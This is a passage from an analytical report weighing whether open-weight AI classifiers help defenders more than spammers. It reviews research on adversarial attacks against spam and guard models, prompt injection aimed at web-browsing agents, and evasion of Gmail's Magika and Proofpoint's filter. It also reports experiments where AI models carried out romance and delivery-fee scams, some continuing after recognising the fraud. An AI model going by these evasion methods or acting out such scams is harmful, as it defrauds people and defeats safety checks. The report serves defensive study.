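Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage by moving to larger models. In their results, attackers needed more computing power to attack larger models, given the same amount of adversarial training by the defender. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more computing power than defending it.

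Larger models needed fewer disguised examples to learn from, but training them to the same level of resistance took more computing because each training step takes more. Each step of an attack on a larger model also takes more computing, because the attacker has to run the classifier during the search.

The comparison leaves out the computing needed to run the classifier afterward. A model 100 times as large needs roughly 100 times as much computing per message. The attacker needs that much only while searching for a disguise, but the provider needs it for every message, which pushes high-volume services toward small classifiers.

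An attacker might also avoid the extra computation by searching for a disguise on a smaller surrogate model and sending only the result to the large classifier. Howe and colleagues tested only attacks run directly on the target. Because disguises often transfer between related models, attacking a large model could take much less computation than they measured.

Howe and colleagues may also have underestimated the defender. They created their training examples with a slow search over text. Newer methods produce such examples with less computation by changing the model's internal numbers, and Howe and colleagues say these methods might be enough to change the slopes in the defender's favor. They also tested adversarial training alone, while a real operator would combine it with other defenses. But one obvious addition, a filter that flags improbable strings of text, failed to stop one of their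 weaker attacks on a sample of messages.

### A disguise in a different place

All the training examples had the added string at the end of the message. When the researchers moved it to 90% of the way through, the larger Pythia spam classifiers kept most of their protection, while the smaller ones improved much more slowly with training or stopped improving. When they put the string at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. That last attack took a lot of computing power, so they ran it only once per model, but other tasks gave similar results.

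An operator can fix this gap by training on strings in every position. It is still worrying that the attacker undid the training just by moving the string, using the same kind of search and string as before. A reworded scam differs from the training examples much more than a moved string does, so there is little reason to expect this training to help against rewording.

Training against strong attacks also protected classifiers from weak ones better than the reverse. Classifiers trained against the white-box attack resisted an attack that used only their outputs. Training against random strings, which are easy to make, lowered the white-box attack's success from above 95% to below 75% on small models and helped larger models even less. An operator who trains only on disguises collected from ordinary spammers may therefore remain vulnerable to an attacker who has the weights. The slopes were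 also worse for the defender against attacks that weren't used in training.

### A guard that trained against an adapting attacker

A newer defense has done well against attackers who revise their attempts. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model for AI agents that browse the web. It checks each page's code and a screenshot of the page for planted instructions that would make the agent leak information or do something its user didn't ask for. The guard has versions with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters.

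Cao and colleagues first trained the guard on about 177,000 examples, roughly half of them harmless, and then on pages with text addressed to the guard. Before this second stage, the larger version caught only 17% of attacks in one test that included such text. Afterward, both versions caught every attack in all tests of this kind.

In the last stage, an automated attacker and the guard took turns. The attacker had up to five tries per example. It received the guard's verdict and reasoning after each try, and kept a record of what had worked on the same website. A separate check discarded attempts that were no longer real attacks. The guard then trained on the attacks that had fooled it.

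In the final test, the attacker had ten tries on websites WARD hadn't seen. Almost nothing got through in the first five, but with all ten, the attacker succeeded on 3.1% to 5.6% of examples. In a separate test on 1,700 text tasks, with a different attack program, about 3% of attacks got past WARD, compared with 46% to 92% for three other defenses.

WARD also raised few false alarms, wrongly flagging about 0.25% of pages during ordinary browsing, compared with 7% and 13% for two versions of an earlier guard. Its published scores imply a false-positive rate of about 1% on test pages where the researchers had inserted harmless text in places an attacker might use.

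These results are much better than those of most defenses in earlier sections, and they suggest that adversarial training works better when the attacker in training can adapt. But ten tries is few compared with the roughly 260 submissions Alibaba's attacker made for an average cluster of posts, and WARD's failure rate rose from near zero to several percent when the limit went from five tries to ten. The attacker in these tests used the guard's answers and not its weights, although Cao and colleagues have published the weights. IBM's guard models were also trained against attacks, but they still failed almost every time once an attacker with the weights could add four tokens.

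WARD's task is probably also easier than catching fraud. An attacker who plants an instruction has to tell the agent to do something, which gives the guard something fairly definite to detect, while a fraudulent invoice can look exactly like a real one.

### What open models have added for defenders

WARD is also evidence that defenders gain from being able to adapt a model. Its smaller version classified 99.3% of its developers' test pages correctly, compared with 68.4% for Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a general open-weight model of the same size, and 96.4% for the best closed model tested. Unadapted guard models trained for other purposes did badly, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b catching 41% of the attacks and Llama Guard 4 catching 23%. WARD had an advantage because its developers built the training and test pages in the same way, but it also did well on four collections from earlier work, one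 of them built by some of the same researchers.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) has the best measurements of what a released guard model adds for ordinary moderation. OpenAI fine-tuned its two guard models from general models it had already released, so comparing each guard model with its base model shows what the second release added. The table also includes Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool.

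| Model | Right under all policies at once | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |

A platform that was already using a general open model would get a modest improvement from the released models, of 11 to 14 points on the strict test and 2.5 to 4 points on the two public sets. OpenAI's unreleased tool scored about 6 points higher than the larger released model on the strict test, so the release narrowed the gap between OpenAI and a small platform but did not close it.

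None of the texts in these tests came from someone trying to get past the models. In a separate OpenAI test, user messages were written to make the model break an instruction from its operator. The smaller guard model followed the operator's instruction 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the general model it was based on. For the larger pair, the figures were 73% and 78%. OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, a use it doesn't recommend, so the rates don't apply directly to moderation. They still suggest a risk, because a moderation model also processes text from people who want to give it instructions.

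Some developers release smaller models to reduce the cost of running them. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, introduce a model with 1.7 billion parameters that reads an operator's policy and scores a message for several categories at once, fast enough for live chat. They warn that a team using a slow or expensive model may be able to review only a fraction of its content.

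Much of the evidence on adoption comes from ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that publishes free moderation software. Its two main tools are Osprey, which applies a platform operator's rules to activity as it happens, and Coop, which organizes the review of flagged content. Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use Osprey. At Bluesky it handles more than 45 million events a day, and the first set of automated rules led to more than 100,000 enforcement actions a day, according to ROOST. Discord's *How ROOST Is Advancing Online Safety* reports that more than 360 million people are on platforms with such tools.

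The clearest cost saving is at Kyodo, a messaging platform run by a small team. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) reports that Kyodo pays $260 a month for Coop, 60% less than the alternatives, which implies a saving of about $390 a month. In its first two weeks using Coop, Kyodo found 19 threats to children's safety that it would otherwise have missed.

These results are useful for small operators, the defenders that withholding a model would hurt most, but they are weak evidence about open weights. Osprey and Coop are open-source programs, and a platform can use both without downloading a language model. ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026) describes how Coop's first version included connections to free detection tools from Google and OpenAI and to a Meta system that matches known images. Kyodo's 19 finds could have come from any of these. Bluesky's count of enforcement actions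 also doesn't show how many were correct or how many harmful posts the rules missed.

Small defenders can sometimes benefit from a model even when its developer doesn't release the weights. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a classifier that detects previously unseen images of child sexual abuse. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), it is free, but only for organizations that apply and can show that they have a way to review and report what it finds. In Commey's terms, OpenAI kept control and gave selected defenders access, so an abuser can't download the classifier and practice on it.

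The disadvantage for operators is that they depend on OpenAI to approve them and keep the service running. By contrast, ROOST describes gpt-oss-safeguard in *A New Milestone for Open Source Safety Infrastructure and Transparency* as a permanent shared resource that nobody can withdraw. Small platforms can build on it, and spammers can practice on it, without worrying that it will disappear.

### What open models have added for scammers

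For attackers, the most relevant measurement concerns the work of talking to victims. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) tested whether AI agents could run a romance scam by themselves, and what it would cost, in an artificial environment with a dating site, a social network and email. According to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), the researchers gave each of 19 models ten runs, without trying to get around any model's safeguards. A run counted as complete when the agent emailed its target to ask for a bank transfer and included payment details.

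Agents completed 21 of the 190 runs (11%), all of them with open models. Closed frontier models generally stopped earlier, and very small models weren't capable enough to finish. The successful runs cost about $0.20 each in model use on average. Francis and colleagues conclude that medium-sized open models could cut the cost of such scams by more than 90% compared with human labor.

The simulated targets were programmed to comply, so the experiment shows that these models will carry out the steps of a romance scam, but not that anyone would fall for it. It also left out account bans. If each of the 190 runs cost about $0.30, the average EconoTimes reports, the total was $57, or $2.71 per completed run once failed runs are counted. A scammer would pay less per completed run by using only the models that work.

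When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI models' advice on fraud, 88.5% of responses gave little that a fraudster could act on. Only 5% to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialized insight, and almost all of those came from open-weight models with safeguards weakened or removed.

But closed access doesn't always stop a scam. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten models play a dishonest seller on a buy-and-sell site, again without getting around any safeguards. Anyone can use these models through a hosted service. The seller offers a free item and asks the buyer to pay for delivery in advance. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 simulated conversations (61%), at a cost of about 2.5 cents per payment. Eight of the ten models played the part in almost every conversation. In 133 conversations, the model playing the seller identified the exchange as a scam and took the money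 anyway.

Each model in Squire's test also played the buyer, and only the most guarded of the four kinds of buyer resisted, so 61% isn't an estimate of how many real people would pay. The hosted models' readiness to take part matters more here. The difference from the romance-scam result may come from the task. Honest sellers also ask for delivery fees, while asking a new romantic contact for a bank transfer is a well-known sign of fraud. For scams that resemble ordinary business, withholding open models might therefore take much less away from scammers than the romance study suggests.

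A hosted model has also done well with real people. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2026), participants texted for a week with an AI agent and a human. At the end, 46% complied with the agent's request and 18% with the human's. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude, a closed model, according to Wired's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026). Some of the gap may reflect which request was more appealing, since the human asked people to play a video game and the agent asked them to try an app it said it had made. Neither request involved paying money.

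The same study found that popular safety filters detected none of the romance-scam conversations, which usually read as harmless until the request for money.

### Which gains can be compared

Some of these figures can be compared directly. Howe and colleagues measured attack and defense in the same unit, on the same classifiers, so their slopes show how one side's gains compare with the other's. OpenAI scored each guard model and the general model it is built on using the same texts. Francis and colleagues ran open and closed models through the same simulated scam.

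Most comparisons between studies don't work.

| Reported figure | Compared with | Not measured |
|---|---|---|
| 46.3% right under all policies, up from 32.5% (OpenAI) | the general model underneath | messages written to evade the model |
| 60% lower monthly cost for Kyodo (ROOST) | other moderation products | share of harmful content missed |
| More than 90% lower cost of a scam (Francis and colleagues) | human labor | real victims, account bans |
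| 2.5 cents per payment (Squire) | no human baseline | real buyers |
| 46% compliance, against 18% (*Love, Lies, and Language Models*) | a human making a different request | payments |

Kyodo's 60% saving is on a software bill and the scammers' 90% saving is on wages, so the percentages don't show that attackers gain more than defenders. The $0.20 and the 2.5 cents aren't comparable either, since the first is the cost of a request for money from a target who always cooperates, and the second is the cost of a payment from a simulated buyer who sometimes refuses.

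We can still calculate how much better a filter would have to be to cancel the scammers' saving. Suppose a scam attempt costs $20 with human labor and a filter stops half of all attempts, so the scammer pays $40 for each attempt that reaches a victim. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $2, that $40 falls to $4. To bring it back to $40, the filter would have to catch 95% of attempts instead of 50%. In the opening section's example, lowering the threshold enough to make the same improvement added thousands of false alarms a day.

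But labor is only part of what a scam costs. If half of the $20 goes on things a language model doesn't make cheaper, such as aged accounts and ways of moving the money, the cost of an attempt falls only to $11. The filter would then need to catch about 73%. An operator can raise these other costs by making new accounts harder to get, without changing the classifier, and the scammer can't lower them by downloading a better model.

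## What real spam, fraud and moderation systems show

Records of deployed systems are better evidence than experiments of which methods spammers use, because researchers choose the attack and the target in an experiment, while real spammers use whatever is cheapest and stop looking once something works. Nobody appears to have published the most useful comparison, in which similar mail providers run public and private versions of one classifier against ordinary spammers. The closest substitutes are a mail filter that has been public for 25 years, a commercial filter that exposed its scores, and a model that anyone could download while Gmail was using it.

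### A filter that spammers can run themselves

SpamAssassin, a free mail filter, first appeared in April 2001. The Apache Software Foundation has run the project since 2004 and was still releasing new versions in 2025. Spammers can download the program and its rules, so they have always been able to test a message against the filter before sending it.

The program adds up points from many checks and by default flags a message that reaches 5. Some checks look for suspicious wording or formatting and are the same for everybody. Others use word weights learned from mail that the operator or a single user has labeled, much like the naive Bayes filters that Dalvi and colleagues tested. The program can also check a message's sender and links against outside databases.

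Suppose a spam message gets 3 points from the public wording rules, 3 from one company's own word weights and 2.5 because its link is on a blocklist, for a total of 8.5. A spammer who runs their own copy of the program can rewrite the message until it matches none of the wording rules. The company's copy still gives it 5.5 points and flags it. But if the rewriting also lowers the company's word score by 1 point, the total falls to 4.5 and the message gets through. Local training therefore gives the company a margin that the spammer can't see, but it may be small.

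Public blocklists of senders date from 1998. A mail server checks whether a list includes the internet address of the machine sending a message. Maintainers add computers that criminals have taken over, providers that willingly host spammers, and machines that send mail to trap addresses no real person uses. Other lists, such as SURBL, cover websites that appear in unsolicited messages. Spammers can check the lists too, but once a website is listed, they have to get another. Operators also install new filtering rules as they are published, although spammers can download the same updates.

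Attackers can try to exploit local training by adding innocent words to spam. At a 2004 conference, the programmer John Graham-Cumming presented two such attacks on POPFile, another filter that learns from its user's mail. One failed, and the other worked but was impractical.

SpamAssassin's long use is good evidence that a filter can remain useful after its rules become public. Without a private version to compare, we can't tell how much extra spam gets through because the rules are public. Rewording spam has also become much more effective. In one study, SpamAssassin classified as legitimate up to 73.7% of spam reworded by a language model, compared with at most 0.4% of spam reworded using a dictionary. Rewording each email with the model cost 0.17 cents. A spammer would still need a sending address and links that no blocklist covers.

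### Scores exposed by a commercial filter

Proofpoint sells mail filtering to companies and keeps its models private. In 2019, researchers built a copy of one of its spam models from scores that the filter wrote into email headers, the technical lines that travel with a message. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in the public register of software flaws, describes how an attacker could use such a copy to write emails that get better scores. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI failures, the researchers used what they learned to get past the live system. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces the record from MITRE's ATLAS catalog of attacks on AI systems, classes the case as an exercise by researchers at Silent Break Security, so it isn't evidence that criminals did the same.

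Outsiders could collect the scores because some customers' mail systems accepted messages to addresses that didn't exist and then returned them with the scores attached. In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint recommended that customers check whether a recipient exists before accepting a message. Customers could also leave the scores out of the headers, which Proofpoint said would not make the filter less effective. Both measures stop outsiders from collecting more scores, but neither affects a copy of the filter that someone has already made.

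Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, a low severity. It said that it updates its spam rules every five minutes, that the copied score was an intermediate one it didn't use directly for blocking, and that the vast majority of customers also ran a second engine. That engine adjusts in real time and separately for each recipient, so a copy made from one batch of scores wouldn't match it. These arguments are reasonable, but Proofpoint was judging its own product and gave no catch rates. An intermediate score can still help an attacker if it tends to rise and fall with the final one. Frequent updates make a copy out of date only if they change how the filter treats the words the attacker relies on.

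The case supports Nicks and colleagues' suggestion that operators return verdicts rather than scores.

### Two open models inside Gmail

Google published the whole model for Magika, a small neural network that recognizes file types. Gmail used it to direct attachments to the right malware scanner. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) found that Gmail was running the same weights anyone could download.

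With white-box access to Magika's weights, researchers made it misidentify 90% of test files by changing at most 13 bytes in each, without breaking the files. With Gmail's permission, they also tested the live service and delivered a malicious document to a second account of their own. The 90% rate applies to Magika alone. To get the document through Gmail, they also had to avoid several other checks and start with malware that popular antivirus programs didn't recognize.

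They then measured how much it would help Gmail to run a private version. They retrained the same design from a different random starting point and tested whether attacks prepared on one version fooled another. Attacks that changed ten bytes succeeded 35% of the time, compared with about 90% when the attacker had the target's own weights. Attackers who trained several models of their own to practice on, and looked for changes that fooled all of them, did almost as well as with the real weights. Google therefore added a stronger defense. Even an attacker with a lot of computing power then had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Gmail now runs the strengthened version, which no longer matches the public one.

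This is the clearest case of an operator facing attackers who might have its exact model. It involves files rather than language, so an attacker can change unused bytes without a reader noticing, which a scammer can't do with words. The results still agree with the earlier transfer experiments, in which keeping the weights private gave only partial protection.

Nasr and colleagues argue that publishing Magika lets security researchers study realistic weaknesses and develop better defenses. The weakness did lead to a fix. But most of the team worked at Google, which could have tested the model without publishing it, and part of the fix was to stop running the public weights. This case supports publishing research models more than it supports running them unchanged.

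Gmail's spam classifier also contains an open component, RETVec, which turns words into numbers for the rest of the classifier to use. Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (*RETVec*, 2023) trained it on words from 157 languages with typing errors added, so that a word and its misspellings get similar numbers. In their tests, attacks that alter characters were over 10% less effective against classifiers using RETVec than against those using other methods.

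Google (2023) reports that switching to RETVec raised Gmail's spam detection rate by 38%, lowered its false-positive rate by 19.4% and cut the model's use of Google's specialized AI chips by 83%. Moving the threshold alone couldn't have reduced both missed spam and false positives. But Google gives only these relative changes, not the underlying rates. Because no filter can catch more than 100% of spam, a 38% increase means the old version caught at most about 72% of the spam in the comparison. The comparison probably covered harder messages that earlier checks had let through. On the hypothetical platform, lowering a false-positive rate of 0.1% by 19.4% would mean about 190 fewer legitimate messages wrongly flagged each day.

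With the saving in computing, a provider can score almost six times as many messages on the same chips, so a better design can help a defender as much as buying a lot more hardware.

Google published RETVec but kept the rest of Gmail's spam classifier private. A spammer with a copy can see which misspellings RETVec recognizes, but not how Gmail scores a message. Publishing one component seems safer than publishing the whole model, as Google did with Magika. But RETVec, like spelling correction, offers little protection against fluent rewording.

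### What a phishing detector's logs contained

Many of the strongest white-box attacks in the research literature rely on gradients, which measure how small changes to a message affect its score. In *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence that criminals use these methods. They first searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures for relevant terms, and the two searches returned only two and six reports.

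They then examined the logs of a security company's phishing detector, which uses several image models to judge screenshots of web pages and passes uncertain cases to human analysts. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages connected with the 40 websites that phishers targeted most. Two of the researchers had to review about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the image models. The others were unlike the detector's training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

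The 100 pages relied on crude changes, mostly to logos and company names, and phishers have used some of these methods for decades. The researchers thought it unlikely that anyone had used gradients to make the pages, but they couldn't rule it out from the finished versions. In 2023 slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* appears to describe the same case. It adds that the pages fooled the model that compares logos, but that other parts of the system caught them.

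The phishers in this study didn't have a copy of the detector. To find out how it classified a page, they would have had to subscribe to the company's product and wait for the page to appear on a blocklist. The study therefore shows how criminals behave toward a private system, not what they would do with a public one. The sample also consists of pages the detector classified with low confidence. An attacker with the weights would try to make pages that the detector classified as harmless with high confidence, and those pages wouldn't be in the sample.

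Apruzzese and colleagues explain the lack of sophisticated attacks mainly by cost. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common, rather than calculating a disguise. Language models have since made it much easier to produce many different messages, so that barrier is probably lower than it was in 2022.

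They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The teams could query the detectors and see each one's score. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The first- and third-placed teams relied on their knowledge of how web pages work. People with that much skill didn't need the detectors' weights, though having them would have saved some queries.

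Later work has found little evidence of criminals using gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper about detecting network break-ins, cites Apruzzese for the view that there is still no concrete evidence of such attacks in that field. It also argues that they are impractical because real attackers don't have access to the deployed model. That is true of most network defenses, but it wasn't true of Magika, and it isn't true of a platform that downloads a guard model and runs it unchanged.

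### Emails that got past every filter

In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that had reached their targets at five companies, which together receive more than 60 million emails a month. Commercial filters removed 17% of these as spam or malicious. Employees reported about 14,000 of the remaining emails each month, and security experts confirmed roughly 500 of those as malicious, or about one in every 100,000 emails delivered. The experts confirmed 5,181 malicious emails in total between January and October 2024.

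About 30% of these emails led to a working phishing page, and almost three-quarters of those pages imitated one of the five companies' login pages. Attackers typically registered a website 24 days before sending the email, presumably because filters distrust new websites. Many also hid their pages from the automated programs that filters use to check links. The typical phishing website appeared in only one reported email, so filters had little chance to learn from earlier victims.

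These findings partly confirm those of Apruzzese and colleagues, since the attackers targeted parts of the system other than the text model. But these attackers were more patient and better organized than the phishers who blurred logos. Filters had probably already removed most of the crude attempts.

Half of the 5,181 emails contained no link or other web content. These emails usually started a fraud that would continue by reply, such as a message from a supposed billing department about an overdue payment. With no website to check, a filter has to rely on the wording and information about the sender. A copy of the text classifier would therefore be more useful to these attackers than to those who have to hide a phishing page. The emails don't show whether any attacker had tested them on a copy.

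### Machine-written spam and phishing

Criminals have started using language models to write emails. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often, using hundreds of thousands of malicious emails detected by the security company Barracuda. The emails date from February 2022 to April 2025, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). By April 2025, language models had written an estimated 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee for a bank transfer. Both shares had risen since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the share of business email compromise had risen much more slowly.

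The researchers had no direct record of whether a person or an AI wrote each email. They assumed that people wrote almost all emails sent before ChatGPT was released, and used those emails to measure how often their detectors wrongly flagged human writing. All three detectors showed a steady increase, and the final figures came from the most precise one.

That makes the figures conservative. If machines wrote a share x of all emails, and a detector flags a share f of human-written emails and a share d of machine-written ones, it flags f(1 − x) + dx of the total. For example, with invented rates of 1% for f and 80% for d, a detector that flagged 51% of emails would mean machines wrote about 63%. The method could overestimate x if human spammers now write more like machines than they did in 2022, for example because they copy phrases from machine-written spam.

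The machine-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than the others, but they weren't more urgent. Some were reworded versions of the same message. Barracuda suggests that attackers were testing which wording got past filters and persuaded more people to click. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, said in TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that attackers mainly use AI to evade spam filters and reduce errors. The emails fit that explanation, but Barracuda had detected all of them, so we can't tell from them whether the rewording worked. Machine-written messages could make up more or less than 51% of the spam that reached inboxes.

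Microsoft (2025) describes a phishing campaign it detected on August 18, 2025. The emails came from a small business's hijacked account, and each had an attachment that looked like a PDF but contained code disguised as business data. Microsoft used its own AI tool, Security Copilot, to analyze the code. The tool assessed it as probably written by AI, partly because it was wordy and needlessly complicated.

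Microsoft's filter blocked the campaign using several other clues, none of which depended on whether a person or a machine had written the code. The emails were addressed to their own sender, with the real targets hidden. The attachment had an unusual file type for a shared document and led to a website with a known connection to phishing. The website also tracked its visitors in a suspicious way. The filter treated the disguised code as a further warning sign, even though that particular disguise was new to it.

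This case shows how a disguise can fail when a filter checks more than the disguised part. But it is one limited campaign that Microsoft chose to describe, and Microsoft sells the filter that caught it. The disguise was also in the attachment's code, so we can't tell from this case how a text classifier would have handled a well-reworded message.

Neither Barracuda nor Microsoft identifies which language models the attackers used. Their reports are good evidence that criminals use language models, but not that they need open ones. The romance-scam cost study found a large difference between open and closed models, but only with simulated targets.

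### Signals outside the text

Large platforms combine text classifiers with other defenses. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe Facebook's spam defenses as four layers that an attacker has to get through.

| Layer | What Facebook checks | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | whether a program is performing the action | bots and scripts |
| Access | whether the account obtained its permissions legitimately | fake or stolen accounts |
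| Activity | whether the account behaves like a normal user's | unusual speed, contacts or mix of actions |
| Application | whether the content breaks a rule | nudity, hate speech |

The text and image classifiers that researchers usually attack belong to the last layer. The first layer also makes it hard to practice attacks on the live system, because it blocks accounts that send many automated queries in a short time. A blocked spammer normally can't tell which layer blocked them. Facebook may also restrict a suspicious account without blocking it, or respond differently to the same post at different times, so the spammer gets confusing feedback.

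The operator's own databases record how old an account is, whom it usually writes to, how many people have reported it and whether a customer has ever paid a particular person. This information changes all the time and isn't in the weights of a downloaded text classifier, so a copy of the model lets a scammer predict only part of the final decision.

These signals would still be useful if the scammer knew exactly how the operator used them. A scammer who learned that a filter treats websites less than 30 days old as suspicious would still have to wait 30 days or take over an older site, whereas rewriting a message to suit a known text classifier takes seconds. An operator therefore gains more from keeping its text model secret than from hiding that it checks a website's age.

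Attackers do sometimes make the extra effort. Boulila and colleagues found phishers who registered websites weeks ahead, and at least 20 of the phishing websites in their data were legitimate small-business sites that criminals had hijacked. The campaign that Microsoft blocked also came from a hijacked business account. A stolen account is particularly useful because it comes with its owner's good history.

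The layers don't fail independently. Suppose a text classifier misses 80% of disguised scams, and three other checks each stop half of the scams that reach them. If the checks are independent, 10% of the scams get through. But if the scammer uses a stolen account that passes all three, 80% get through. The text classifier is then the main remaining defense, so a copy of it becomes much more useful to the attacker.

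Relying on account history also harms honest users. A new business looks much like a scammer because it has a new website, a new mail account and customers who have never paid it before. Operators that give these signals too much weight would flag many newcomers.

### Evasions that leave no record

Companies' logs contain mostly the attacks that failed, which can make attackers look less skilled than they are. Suppose spammers send 9,000 crudely disguised messages and 1,000 skillfully disguised ones, and a filter catches 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. The log of blocked messages contains 8,100 crude disguises and 100 skillful ones. Skillful disguises make up about 1% of that log, but half of the 1,800 messages that got through.

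User reports fill only part of this gap, because people also find crude scams easier to recognize. The emails that Boulila and colleagues studied and the posts that escaped moderation in Alibaba's EvoHarmBench both came from user reports, so neither collection would include a scam that its victim never recognized. Platforms also can't see attackers practicing on a downloaded model.

Some companies may not be looking for attacks on their models. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies by Kumar and colleagues, in which most participants didn't know how to respond to such attacks. Such a company would probably record a successful evasion as an ordinary missed scam.

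Companies also choose what to publish. A firm that sells filters has a reason to describe attacks it stopped, as Microsoft did, and to play down a flaw in its own product, as Proofpoint may have done. But it also has a reason to make the threat sound serious enough to justify buying a filter. Researchers prefer to publish attacks that work. Outside tests of deployed systems, such as Miao's (2023) test of Google's phishing-page detector, are useful partly because the companies don't control them, but they show what researchers can do rather than what criminals have done.

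An operator could get a fairer count by having experts check a random sample of delivered messages, but successful scams are rare. Boulila and colleagues' figures imply about one confirmed malicious email per 100,000 delivered. If employees report only one in ten malicious emails, the true rate is about one in 10,000, and experts would have to read 100,000 randomly chosen emails to find about ten. They would have to read far more to measure how many of the senders had used a copy of the filter, even if they could identify those senders.
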